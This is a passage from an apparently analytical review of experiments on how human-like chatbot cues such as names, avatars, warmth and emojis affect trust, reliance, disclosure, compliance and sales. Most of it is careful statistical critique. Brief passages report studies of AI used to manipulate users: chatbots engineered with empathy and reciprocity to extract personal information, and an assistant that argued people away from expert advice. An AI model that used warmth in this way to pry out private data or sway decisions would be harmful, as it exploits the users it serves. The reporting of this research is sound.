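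All customers saw the same chatbot, so this pattern does not measure the effect of giving it a name. Customers may have used the name because the conversation was going badly, as people sometimes do when they scold someone. The researchers' checks also suggest that some of the anger arose during the chat. The field data make it more plausible that the laboratory result holds beyond imagined camera purchases, but the evidence for cause and effect comes from the experiments.

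Crolic and colleagues thought the problem might disappear once chatbots could converse well enough to meet people's expectations. Language models have since made fluent conversation normal. But Jamie failed because it had no clear answer about the camera and could not settle the delivery date, not because its language was clumsy. A fluent assistant without access to the company's stock or delivery system would fail in the same way, and its fluency might raise expectations further.

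### Errors and forgiveness

Human-like cues could also protect trust after a mistake. Crolic and colleagues cite De Visser and colleagues (2016), who found that trust in more human-like agents broke down less easily. This may be because people expect a computer to be right every time but allow a person the occasional error. If so, a name could raise expectations of helpfulness while lowering expectations of accuracy, and its effect would depend on the kind of failure.

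Law and colleagues tested for such protection by randomly assigning 251 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, to six versions of a customer-service chatbot for an invented bank. The human-like version was called Robin, had a human avatar and used phrases such as "I am happy to help you". The plain version introduced itself as an automated agent and gave brief, impersonal replies.

Everyone asked about loan interest rates, then about applying for a loan, and finally for an appointment with an adviser. In some versions the chatbot failed to understand the second request, then either recovered when the customer rephrased it (a repair) or failed again and left the task unfinished. Participants rated their trust for each task and overall, on seven-point scales.

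| Version | First task | Second task | Third task | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, no breakdown | 5.98 | 5.64 | 5.61 | 5.32 |
| Plain, no breakdown | 5.24 | 4.77 | 5.23 | 4.72 |
| Robin, breakdown repaired | 5.37 | 4.88 | 5.38 | 4.84 |
| Plain, breakdown repaired | 5.32 | 4.55 | 5.32 | 4.59 |
| Robin, breakdown not repaired | 5.83 | 1.40 | 5.21 | 3.46 |
| Plain, breakdown not repaired | 5.16 | 1.33 | 5.06 | 3.29 |

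The first task is the simplest test of the human-like cues because nothing had gone wrong yet. Trust averaged 5.73 for Robin and 5.24 for the plain chatbot, a *d* of about 0.38, which is almost exactly Klein's average. Despite Law and colleagues' doubts about human-likeness, this comparison supports a small effect on trust at first contact.

Robin also had a significant advantage of about 0.3 points in overall trust. Some of this may have come from a difference between the groups, because people who used Robin reported slightly greater past satisfaction with customer-service chatbots, which strongly predicted trust. By a rough calculation, this could explain about half of Robin's advantage. Alternatively, a pleasant chat with Robin may have improved people's opinion of chatbots in general.

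An unrepaired breakdown lowered overall trust by about 1.6 points, roughly five times Robin's advantage, but a repair prevented most of that loss. A bank with a limited budget would therefore gain more trust by helping its chatbot recover from misunderstandings than by giving it a name and an avatar.

Human-likeness did not significantly change how much trust people lost after a breakdown. In the second task, trust in both chatbots fell almost to the bottom of the scale when the breakdown went unrepaired. If people had forgiven Robin, the human-like chatbot, its score should have stayed higher, especially since it apologised for not understanding while the plain chatbot replied "Request not identified." The scores are weaker evidence against a larger loss of trust in Robin, because they could hardly have fallen any further.

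After an unrepaired breakdown, overall trust was 1.9 points lower for Robin and 1.4 points lower for the plain chatbot. The margin of error for the difference between these losses is about 0.8 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate tendency for users to either forgive Robin more than the plain chatbot or punish it more.

Trust recovered in the third task, a pattern Law and colleagues call trust resilience. The wording of the questions probably helped, because they covered only the support people had received on that task. People's lower overall ratings show that they had not forgotten the failure. Someone may reasonably trust a chatbot to book an appointment after it has failed to explain loan applications, without forgiving the earlier failure.

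The bank experiment is consistent with the results on anger, because Law and colleagues did not try to make anyone angry, and Crolic and colleagues found no significant harm from Jamie among neutral customers. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that human-like cues help slightly in ordinary use, offer little protection after a serious failure, and do harm when a customer arrives angry and leaves without a full answer.

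### Mismatched cues

Expectations can also come from other cues, such as a chatbot's picture. Chen, Li and Ham argue that a human-like picture makes mechanical replies disappointing. In their experiment, 248 people in China watched a video of someone asking a chatbot for help with insomnia. The chatbot had either a human-like drawing or a picture of a robot, and its wording was either human-like or mechanical. Participants rated how willing they would be to tell it ten kinds of personal information, from their taste in music to their longest relationship.

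| Average willingness (seven-point scale) | Human-like wording | Mechanical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like picture | 5.36 | 4.06 |
| Robot picture | 5.08 | 4.47 |

Human-like wording raised willingness by 1.3 points with the human-like picture and by 0.6 points with the robot picture. The difference between these gains was statistically significant (p = 0.03), evidence that the cues interact. The picture had no significant effect on average.

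The evidence for harm from a mismatch is weaker. With mechanical wording, people were 0.4 points less willing to disclose to a chatbot with the human-like picture than to one with the robot picture, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.065). The averages also don't support a general rule that cues should match, because the robot picture scored 0.6 points higher with human-like wording than with mechanical wording. A company with a mechanical script might do better to avoid a human-like picture, but making the script more human-like should help with either picture.

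The two scripts also differed in more than friendliness. The human-like chatbot promised targeted advice and suggested trying mindfulness meditation, while the mechanical one answered "Mindfulness meditation." and cited an online encyclopedia. A more helpful reply may therefore explain part of the gain in willingness. Chen, Li and Ham excluded 88 of the 336 people they recruited, for reasons such as failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, which could have made the groups less comparable.

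Other experiments do not show the same benefit from matching. Chen, Li and Ham describe work by Sah and Peng (2015) on a health website, where human-like language encouraged disclosure but human-like pictures discouraged it by making people more self-conscious. Neither cue significantly changed the effect of the other, so adding a human-like picture to human-like language could reduce disclosure even though the two match.

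*The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* reports an experiment in which the same people rated several versions of a healthcare chatbot. Human-like wording raised ratings of the chatbot's likeability, sociability and friendliness from 4.57 to 5.60. A moderately human-like appearance scored higher than a less human-like one when the wording was machine-like (4.52 against 4.20), but about the same when the wording was human-like.

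In that experiment, a more human appearance partly made up for mechanical language, whereas in the insomnia experiment it seemed to make the effect of mechanical language worse. The difference may be due to the outcomes measured, since a face can make a chatbot look friendlier without making people want to tell it about their relationships.

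## Trust measured by what users do

The people who rated Robin, the friendly bank chatbot, as more trustworthy did not have to give it any money. Economists usually study trust by giving people something to lose. Their standard method is the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. One player, the investor, decides how much money to send to another, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. Sending more increases the total the two players can earn, but the trustee does not have to return any of it.

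In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), participants played one round of this game with a chatbot they had just talked to. Each participant started with 100 points, which the researchers later converted into a cash bonus. If a participant sent *x* points, the chatbot received 3*x* and chose an amount *y* to return, so the participant finished with 100 − *x* + *y*.

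| Points sent | Chatbot receives | Participant's total if it returns nothing | If it returns a third | If it returns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 120 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 150 |

Users gain from sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives. People may also send more because they enjoy gambling or don't care about a small bonus, so the amount sent doesn't measure trust alone. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so such people are unlikely to explain a difference between versions.

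The researchers said they did not know how the chatbot would decide, but told participants that it was motivated to maximise its own points. In a single round, a trustee with only that motive keeps everything. Anyone who took this information literally should therefore have sent nothing, however friendly the chatbot had been, which made the game a demanding test of human-like design.

### What users notice

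Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, most of them at Google, first studied what makes a chatbot seem human. They had 1,100 people in ten countries chat in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. The conversations covered everyday topics such as food, and the researchers instructed the chatbot not to pass itself off as a person. Afterwards, 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious. About 76% said they would prefer an even more human-like system.

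When users were asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective, 23% its response speed and 18% its authenticity. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. Many people will evidently rate a chatbot's consciousness if a questionnaire asks about it, but hardly anyone brings it up unprompted, so the 75% figure may reflect the question more than what users believe.

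These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two researchers who sorted a sample of 100 by hand often disagreed with each other. The categories also combine praise and complaints. The 23% who mentioned speed include people who thought the chatbot replied too fast to be human, so a designer can't tell from this figure whether to add a delay.

Average ratings of human-likeness were higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98 on a five-point scale) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). The researchers had not predicted this grouping but noticed it in the data. Part of the gap could come from differences in how people in each country use rating scales.

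### More messages but no more money

In the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used these observations to design an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of cues independently, which made four versions of the chatbot. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

The first package, "design characteristics", covered the chatbot's appearance and delivery. The human-like version had a picture of a person and the name Alex, or a local equivalent. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a picture of a robot and gave quick, neutral and uniform replies. The second package, "conversational sociability", made the chatbot either warm, empathetic and curious about the user, or factual and focused on the task. The experiment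 cannot isolate the effect of the name. When Reani and colleagues varied the name separately, they detected no effect on trust.

Human-like design characteristics raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, and sociability raised them by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.39 points (the regression coefficient is 0.386), about the sum of the separate effects. The table compares the version with both to the version with neither. The first *d* is calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

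| Outcome | Result for the most human-like version | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of human-likeness | 0.39 points higher | about 0.32 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | more | 0.25 |
| Points sent in the trust game | no difference | 0.002 |

Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either. Klein's average combines responses like these, which can evidently vary widely within one experiment.

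The rise in messages is a change in behaviour that companies may value if they want people to keep chatting, but it is weak evidence that people liked the chatbot more. The sociable chatbot was instructed to ask follow-up questions, and answering one, such as a question about a favourite dish, adds a message. The human-like chatbot also wrote more, without being instructed to, and users may have matched its length. The size of the effect is a little uncertain because the measure is described as the number of messages in the paper's text but as message length in the matching chart.

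### What the equivalence test rules out

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the data are precise enough to rule out any effect big enough to matter. They have to decide what counts as big enough, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose a *d* of 0.20 in either direction.

The researchers used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of 0.20 standard deviations or more and the other to rule out a loss that large. They call two groups equivalent if the data rule out both. The amounts of money people sent met this standard in every comparison with the plainest chatbot. If those amounts had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, the tests would rule out an average change of six points or more out of 100.

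These results do not rule out smaller changes. With about 600 people per version, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the most human-like chatbot runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12. An effect of 0.1 would fit the data, and it might matter to a company with millions of customers.

We might also have expected an effect of about that size. Reani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between how human-like a financial adviser seemed and how much people trusted its competence. If that link were entirely causal and also applied to money, a rise of 0.32 standard deviations in perceived humanness would raise the amount sent by about 0.12 standard deviations. That is at the very top of the interval, so the experiment is evidence against this modest prediction but does not quite exclude it.

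The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 12 to 35 times more likely if the cues had no effect than if they had the kind of effect the researchers specified as the alternative. This supports the same conclusion, although the numbers depend on that alternative.

### Why the money did not follow

The human-like versions raised seven of the ten ratings of the chatbot's human qualities, but not those for intelligence, competence and consciousness. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues use this to explain the result for trust. They argue that people trust an AI system when they think it is capable and shares their goals, and that a human-like manner changes neither belief. On this view, a human-like manner would increase trust only if people already held both beliefs about the system.

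This agrees with Kelly's finding that a social style improved ratings of warmth but not of competence. It explains the trust game less convincingly, because the chatbot needs no skill to return points. Players mainly need to believe that it is fair. Ratings of warmth and morality rose, and these are closer to fairness than competence is, but people still sent no more money. The statement that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points may have decided what players thought of its motives before its manner could influence them.

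The experiment didn't vary the chatbot's competence or goals, so it cannot test the explanation directly. Repeating the game without the statement about the chatbot's motives could do so. If players then gave a warm chatbot more money, the problem would have been the instructions, not a general failure of human-like design to create trust.

The study also covered only brief text chats about harmless subjects, and a worried patient or someone hearing a human voice might react differently. All four versions used the same August 2024 model, which is friendly by default, so even the plainest version was not very mechanical. The researchers excluded 1,212 people, mostly for failing attention checks, leaving 2,400. They wrote an analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering it before they collected the data.

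### Brazil and Japan

The average could also combine opposite effects in different countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report signs of this for Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's engagement, self-reported trust and willingness to use the chatbot again, and made them more likely to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, people who used the version with human-like design but little sociability were less trusting, less willing to use it again and less likely to see it as a friend.

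The researchers suggest that Japanese users' familiarity with human-like machines may make them quicker to notice when a machine's manner seems inauthentic. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot's instructions were in English in every country, and an instruction to be informal produced a more jarring style in Japanese than in Portuguese. In that case, the countries differed in their chatbots as well as their users.

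Both explanations may be premature. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect a *d* of 0.40 but not the smaller effects that the full sample showed. The country charts compare three human-like versions with the plainest chatbot on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five would still be statistically significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory and say these do not support definitive conclusions about any one country.

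The contrast also concerns what people said about trust, not how much money they sent. The Japanese reaction was to a casual chatbot that showed little warmth, not to the most human-like version. A company choosing a design for Japan could reasonably run its own test there because of these results, but the results are too uncertain to support the paper's broader conclusion that the same design builds trust in some cultures and undermines it in others.

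### Accepting right and wrong answers

Chatbot users are more likely to believe a wrong answer than to send a chatbot money in the hope of getting it back. To study this risk, researchers need to know which answers are correct. Accepting an answer is justified reliance if the answer is correct and mistaken reliance if it is wrong.

An early study, *Rel-A.I* (2024), reports that adding a greeting to a language model's reply made the model seem warmer, more competent and more human-like, and that people relied on it more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, by contrast, found no rise in perceived competence. If people rely on a system when they think it is capable, a greeting that makes it seem more capable could increase reliance where general friendliness does not. However, the link between these perceptions and reliance is a correlation.

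*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examines correct and incorrect chatbot answers separately. In the study, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three correct answers and three incorrect ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones and made the same factual claims. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered correctly and could search the web as much as they liked.

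The table shows how the warm style changed the odds of each outcome.

| Chatbot's answer | What the participant did | Odds ratio for the warm style | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | agreed with the chatbot | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Right | agreed with the chatbot | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Wrong | chose the correct answer | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Right or wrong | chose the correct answer | 1.2 | 0.23 |

The first two odds ratios are almost the same, so the warm style may have made people agree more often in both cases. Because only the first result is statistically significant, Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to mistaken reliance. But one *p*-value just below 0.05 and another just above it are not evidence that warmth has a different effect when the answer is wrong.

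This would also explain why accuracy barely changed. The chatbot was right half of the time, so extra agreement helped on some questions and hurt on others. Each question also had four options, so someone who accepted a wrong answer because of the chatbot's warmth might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. Outside the laboratory, a good assistant is right far more often, so a warm style could even raise people's overall accuracy while making them more likely to accept the occasional mistake.

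The effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to almost 4. The statistical model also adjusts for things participants reported after seeing the chatbot's answers, such as their trust in chatbots and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If the warm style influenced those reports, the adjustment could distort the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

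Warmth did not significantly change how often people checked the answers. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. A friendlier manner may therefore influence people who are unsure what to believe without persuading careful users to stop checking.

### Human-like advisers in other decisions

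Other experiments do not show that a human-like style makes people follow advice more often. In two studies with 348 people in total, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026, *More Isn't Always Better*) had participants predict things like a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, using advice from AI systems that were right 70% of the time. Participants found a panel of three advisers more useful in some tasks when its presentation was more human-like. On average, though, they performed no better or worse and were no more likely to follow the panel's advice. Tsuchiya and Baba took their plain panel from an earlier study, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

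In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city's plan for flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its tone was either neutral or warm, the warm version using praise and emojis, and for some people it explained its points with analogies from their job or hobbies.

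Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, depending on the version. Warmth had no detectable effect on these decisions. Without the analogies, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, reducing the shift in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. This disadvantage disappeared when the assistant used the analogies. The researchers suggest that people may have read praise as an attempt to persuade them, or thought emojis made the assistant seem less competent in a discussion of flood risk.

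The experiment shows that a plain assistant can persuade many people not to follow experts, but whether they were right to change their minds is unknown because neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer. Participants rated even the neutral version as slightly warm, as they did in *The Decision to Verify*, which may have limited the effect of making it friendlier.

What an assistant says can affect users' decisions more than its manner does. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. Matching the AI's manner to the user's personality did not reliably change the rankings. When the AI framed the same evidence around the user's circumstances and values, the proportion who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, but people did not rate this AI as more trustworthy, likeable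 or intelligent.

That result shows that trust ratings can fail to predict behaviour. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that the tailored arguments had no effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, but their decisions with real money were no different.

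*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0.02) between people's general tendency to see human qualities in objects and how much they relied on chatbots. The chatbots wrote in standard English or in the style of a particular community, such as African American English.

Reminding people that they are using a machine may be more effective than changing how it talks. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people five-minute videos that described language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental abilities. In a follow-up with 604 people, those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The videos did not change how the chatbot talked, so the finding applies more to how companies describe their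 products than to how they write the chatbot's lines.

These experiments provide no clear evidence that human-like cues increase justified reliance. One experiment provides some evidence that they increase mistaken reliance, but its sample was modest and the *p*-value was not far below 0.05. Justified reliance may have risen equally in that experiment, so the more likely danger is that warmth makes people somewhat more agreeable in general.

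### After many conversations

People might learn from experience which advice to trust, and any influence of a friendly manner would then fade. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn this. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the version.

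Participants' trust started high and fell only when they had evidence of mistakes. When they found out the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which models to follow. They followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the consistently wrong model 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

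Jones and colleagues' results suggest that experience alone would not correct an effect of warmth, although their study did not vary human-like cues. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem may not discover for months that the answer was wrong. The researchers also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, but this is only a correlation across conversations, because they did not tell some models to flatter and others not to.

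In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 adults in Britain to different versions of a language model and asked them to chat with it every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion and personal disclosures, and to make others cold and formal.

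In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful. But their users reported more sadness at the end of conversations, and this difference grew over the month.

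They also reported slightly more reliance, by 2.7 points out of 100. The reliance questions covered acting on the model's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and a gain this small could come from any of these. The extra reliance could be justified or mistaken, because the researchers did not deliberately include both right and wrong advice.

Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test because people may not report their attachment accurately. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, but it was also elevated for the coldest version, so relationship-seeking and colder models did not differ significantly overall. People who had chatted for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye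 as people in a separate study who had chatted only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Over four weeks, the appeal of a human-like manner faded while users' sadness at the end of conversations grew. It is still unknown how repeated use affects mistaken reliance, because Jones and colleagues varied accuracy, Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, and neither study varied both. An experiment that varied both for several weeks could show whether people take longer to stop trusting a friendly chatbot once it starts making mistakes.

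## Compliance with requests and purchases

In *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020) studied a bank's chatbot that asked people to fill in a questionnaire, which they could agree to do with one click. In other experiments, people were asked for personal details, belongings or money. Comparing these studies gives some idea of whether human-like cues still increase compliance when the request is more demanding.

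### A bank's request for feedback

Participants, recruited through Facebook groups in Germany, asked the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. They typed in their own words, which IBM's Watson Assistant interpreted. After answering, the chatbot asked whether they would spend five to seven minutes on questions about the conversation.

Unlike the plain version, the human-like version introduced itself as Alex, said hello and goodbye, called itself "I", and made small talk. It asked "How are you?" and "Have you used a chatbot before?", and gave an empathetic reply that fitted each answer.

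Adam and colleagues combined these cues with the foot-in-the-door technique, which means asking for something small before something large. Freedman and Fraser (1966) phoned housewives with a few questions about household products, then asked three days later to send researchers round for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. These women were twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request. The usual explanation is that people who have agreed once want to stay consistent. In the bank experiment, the small request was to rate the chatbot from one to five stars.

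The two designs and the two ways of asking made four versions. The table shows how many people agreed to fill in the questionnaire.

| | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire request only | 63% | 84% |
| Star rating first, then questionnaire | 77% | 95% |

After adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics, Adam and colleagues found an odds ratio for compliance of 4.0 for the human-like cues and 2.5 for the star rating. Compliance rose from 63% to 84% with the human-like chatbot, so its users were about 1.3 times as likely to comply. Adam and colleagues describe them as almost four times as likely, but that figure refers to the odds. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 10 for the first odds ratio, so the effect could be modest or very large.

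The human-like cues raised agreement by 21 percentage points without the star rating and by 18 points with it. Adam and colleagues expected the foot-in-the-door technique to work better on people who felt more social presence, because those people would want to look consistent to the chatbot, but found no evidence that it did. They also report that social presence mediated the effect of the cues.

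### Exclusions and the meaning of "Yes"

The analysis included only 153 of the 308 people who started the experiment. Of the rest, 32 did not finish, 97 failed a check, 22 refused to give a star rating and four found the scenario unrealistic.

The checks are a problem because they were about the treatments themselves. One question was whether the chatbot had given its name or asked how the participant was. Someone who had paid little attention and answered "no" would fail this check after using the human-like chatbot but pass it after using the plain one. If inattentive people are also less willing to fill in questionnaires, removing more of them from the human-like group would raise that group's agreement rate. Adam and colleagues do not report how many people they removed from each group, so the size of any bias is unknown.

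The 22 people excluded for refusing to give a star rating all came from the foot-in-the-door groups, the only ones asked for one. Most of them would probably have refused the longer questionnaire too. If the groups were of similar size and all 22 had refused the questionnaire, about two thirds of the people who got the small request would have agreed to it, compared with about 74% of those who did not. The apparent benefit of the foot-in-the-door technique could therefore come entirely from these exclusions. The exclusions matter less for the effect of human-like cues, because both the plain and the human-like chatbot asked for star ratings.

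The comparison between the two groups that got only the large request is least affected by the refusals. Each group had roughly 40 people, so the 21-point gap between them has a margin of error of almost 20 points.

The study also tested the cues together, and some of them resemble persuasion techniques. "How are you?" and "Have you used a chatbot before?" are small requests that people had to answer before the large one, so the small talk may have worked partly as a foot-in-the-door technique. Alex also asked for help to improve itself, while the plain chatbot asked for feedback to improve the interaction in general. People may find it harder to refuse a person or chatbot that asks for help for itself.

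Finally, participants who agreed did not have to follow through, because the conversation ended once they clicked "Yes" or "No". Agreement in a chat can overstate what people will do, as with the donations promised to Jessie, the charity chatbot. The participants had also volunteered for a study, so they may have been more willing to answer questions than customers who only want to know about their debit card.

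### Comfort and help

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested the effects of a chatbot's name and picture separately from those of its wording. In their experiment, 244 people labelled 20 images with a chatbot they knew was an AI. It gave the right answer for the first 12 images and the wrong one for the other eight, then apologised and blamed its working conditions, including dust, poor cooling and long hours.

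The chatbot was named either Jamie, with a cartoon silhouette of a person, or AI-Bot-002, with a picture of a robot. Independently of the name and picture, its wording was either emotional or factual, and it either used emojis or did not. The researchers scored how much comfort participants offered in their replies and asked them how willing they would be to help the chatbot, for example by correcting a wrong label.

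| Cue | Comfort in participants' messages | Stated willingness to help |
|---|---|---|
| Human name and picture | more | no significant difference |
| Emotional wording | more | higher (4.11 against 3.76 out of 5) |
| Emojis | more | no significant difference |

The emotional wording therefore changed both what people wrote and what they said they would do, while the name and picture had a detectable effect only on what they wrote. This is consistent with the financial-adviser experiment, in which communication style increased perceived humanness more than the name David did.

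Comforting words take little effort, and most people know what to say to a chatbot that calls its situation frustrating and disgusting. A factual report about dust gives them much less to respond to. Participants also expressed their willingness to help only in a questionnaire, and did not have to correct any more labels.

*Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* (2025) compared a traditional agent with one that took on the personality of a household appliance. Both tried to persuade people to use less energy, and their effectiveness did not differ significantly. The improvement was statistically significant with the traditional agent (p = 0.022) but not with the personified one (p = 0.069). These results are too close to show that the traditional agent worked better, and the study could have missed a useful difference in either direction because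 its sample was small.

### Selling clothes through a chatbot

*Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) tested human-like cues on real customers who were selling used clothes to an American clothing retailer. The researchers built a Facebook Messenger chatbot to handle the deals. Customers described their clothes and received a cash offer. Those who accepted gave the details needed for a shipping label, and a deal counted as complete when the customer obtained the label.

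The researchers switched three cues on or off at random:

- **Social presence:** a human name, informal wording, read receipts and the sign that someone is typing. One customer might meet "Teddy", another an "automated service bot".
- **Delay:** replies arrived at the speed of someone typing 70 words a minute, not instantly.
- **Humour:** the chatbot told one of four jokes before making its offer. Without this cue, it asked customers to wait while it worked out the total.

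Over about six weeks in late 2018, 323 people started a conversation and 27 of them (8.4%) completed a deal. The completion rate was 6.7 percentage points higher with one cue than with none, 5.0 points higher with two and 10.8 points higher with all three. The estimate for three cues was only just statistically significant, and the estimate for two cues was not significant.

These percentages describe very few people. The table gives the numbers of customers that the published averages imply.

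| Step reached | No cues (43 people) | One cue (119) | Two cues (117) | Three cues (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the size of the box | 4 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| Gave a postal address | 2 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Gave legal name and phone number | 1 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Completed the deal | 1 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

Only one customer completed a deal with the plain chatbot. An exact test, which suits small counts better than the regression, gives a *p*-value of about 0.11 for the difference between no cues and three cues. Two more sales in the plain group would have greatly reduced the estimated benefit.

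Schanke and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 546 customers in the summer of 2019, varying only the social presence cues. These cues raised completed deals by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.046), with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 10 points. This result is more convincing than the first because it comes from a larger sample and a simpler comparison. It is also closer to the designers' original claim, although the experiment still did not separate the name from the informal wording and typing signals.

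When the researchers looked at the cues separately in the first experiment, humour raised completed deals by 6.7 points. Social presence raised them by 1.8 points and delay reduced them by 1.2, but neither estimate was significant. The social presence estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with the 5 points found later. Humour may have helped because customers liked the joke, or because it gave them something to read while other customers only waited.

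Given the result for delay, designers have little reason to slow a chatbot down on purpose. Schanke and colleagues also asked 426 paid online workers to rate different versions, and the workers liked the slow chatbot less than the plain one. But they had a special reason to dislike it, since waiting lowered their hourly pay.

### Personal information

Customers take more of a risk when they give an unfamiliar chatbot their legal name, address and phone number than when they rate it. Schanke and colleagues found that human-like cues affected whether customers gave their name and phone number, but made no significant difference to whether they gave the size of the box. They suggest that the cues make people more willing to share sensitive details, and that this partly explains the extra sales.

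This is less certain because the counts are small. Of the customers who gave a box size, all seven who used the chatbot with three human-like cues went on to give everything else, compared with one of the four who used the plain chatbot. The whole difference between the early and late steps in these two groups comes from three people who dropped out. They may have wanted to protect their privacy, lost interest or disliked the offer.

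Chen, Li and Ham summarise other experiments on disclosure to chatbots and similar agents with more or less human-like pictures. Stock and colleagues (2023) found that people disclosed more to a highly human-like chatbot, Pickard and Roster (2020) found more disclosure to an agent without a face, and Lee and Lee (2023) found no significant difference. The effect of a face could depend on how embarrassing the information is.

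How a chatbot talks may influence users more than a picture does. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots using empathy and reciprocity drew out more personal information than benign ones.

### A bargaining frame of mind

The retailer normally offered $3.50 for each item of clothing. In the first experiment, Schanke and colleagues randomly raised or lowered this amount, mostly by less than a dollar, to see how much the price mattered to customers.

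When the chatbot had all three human-like cues, each extra dollar per item raised the completion rate by about 15 percentage points. With the plain chatbot, an extra dollar lowered it by about 6 points, but not significantly. The difference between the two effects was significant, and the researchers conclude that a sufficiently human-like chatbot makes customers more sensitive to the offer.

They explain this by a change in how customers think about the price. Customers may see a computer's offer as the output of a formula, which there is no point in disputing. A person's offer might be opportunistic or just inconsistent, so customers ask themselves whether it is fair. On this account, human-like cues make customers think as they would when bargaining with a person.

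The idea has some support from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people rejected low offers more often when they came from a person than from a computer. But Schanke and colleagues also cite Torta and colleagues (2013), who found that people rejected offers from a computer more often.

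If the account is right, a retailer that makes its chatbot more human-like and then lowers its offers to save money could lose everything it gained. In the statistical model, the three cues raise completed deals by about 11 points at the usual price. The advantage disappears at around $3 per item and grows to about 32 points at $4.50.

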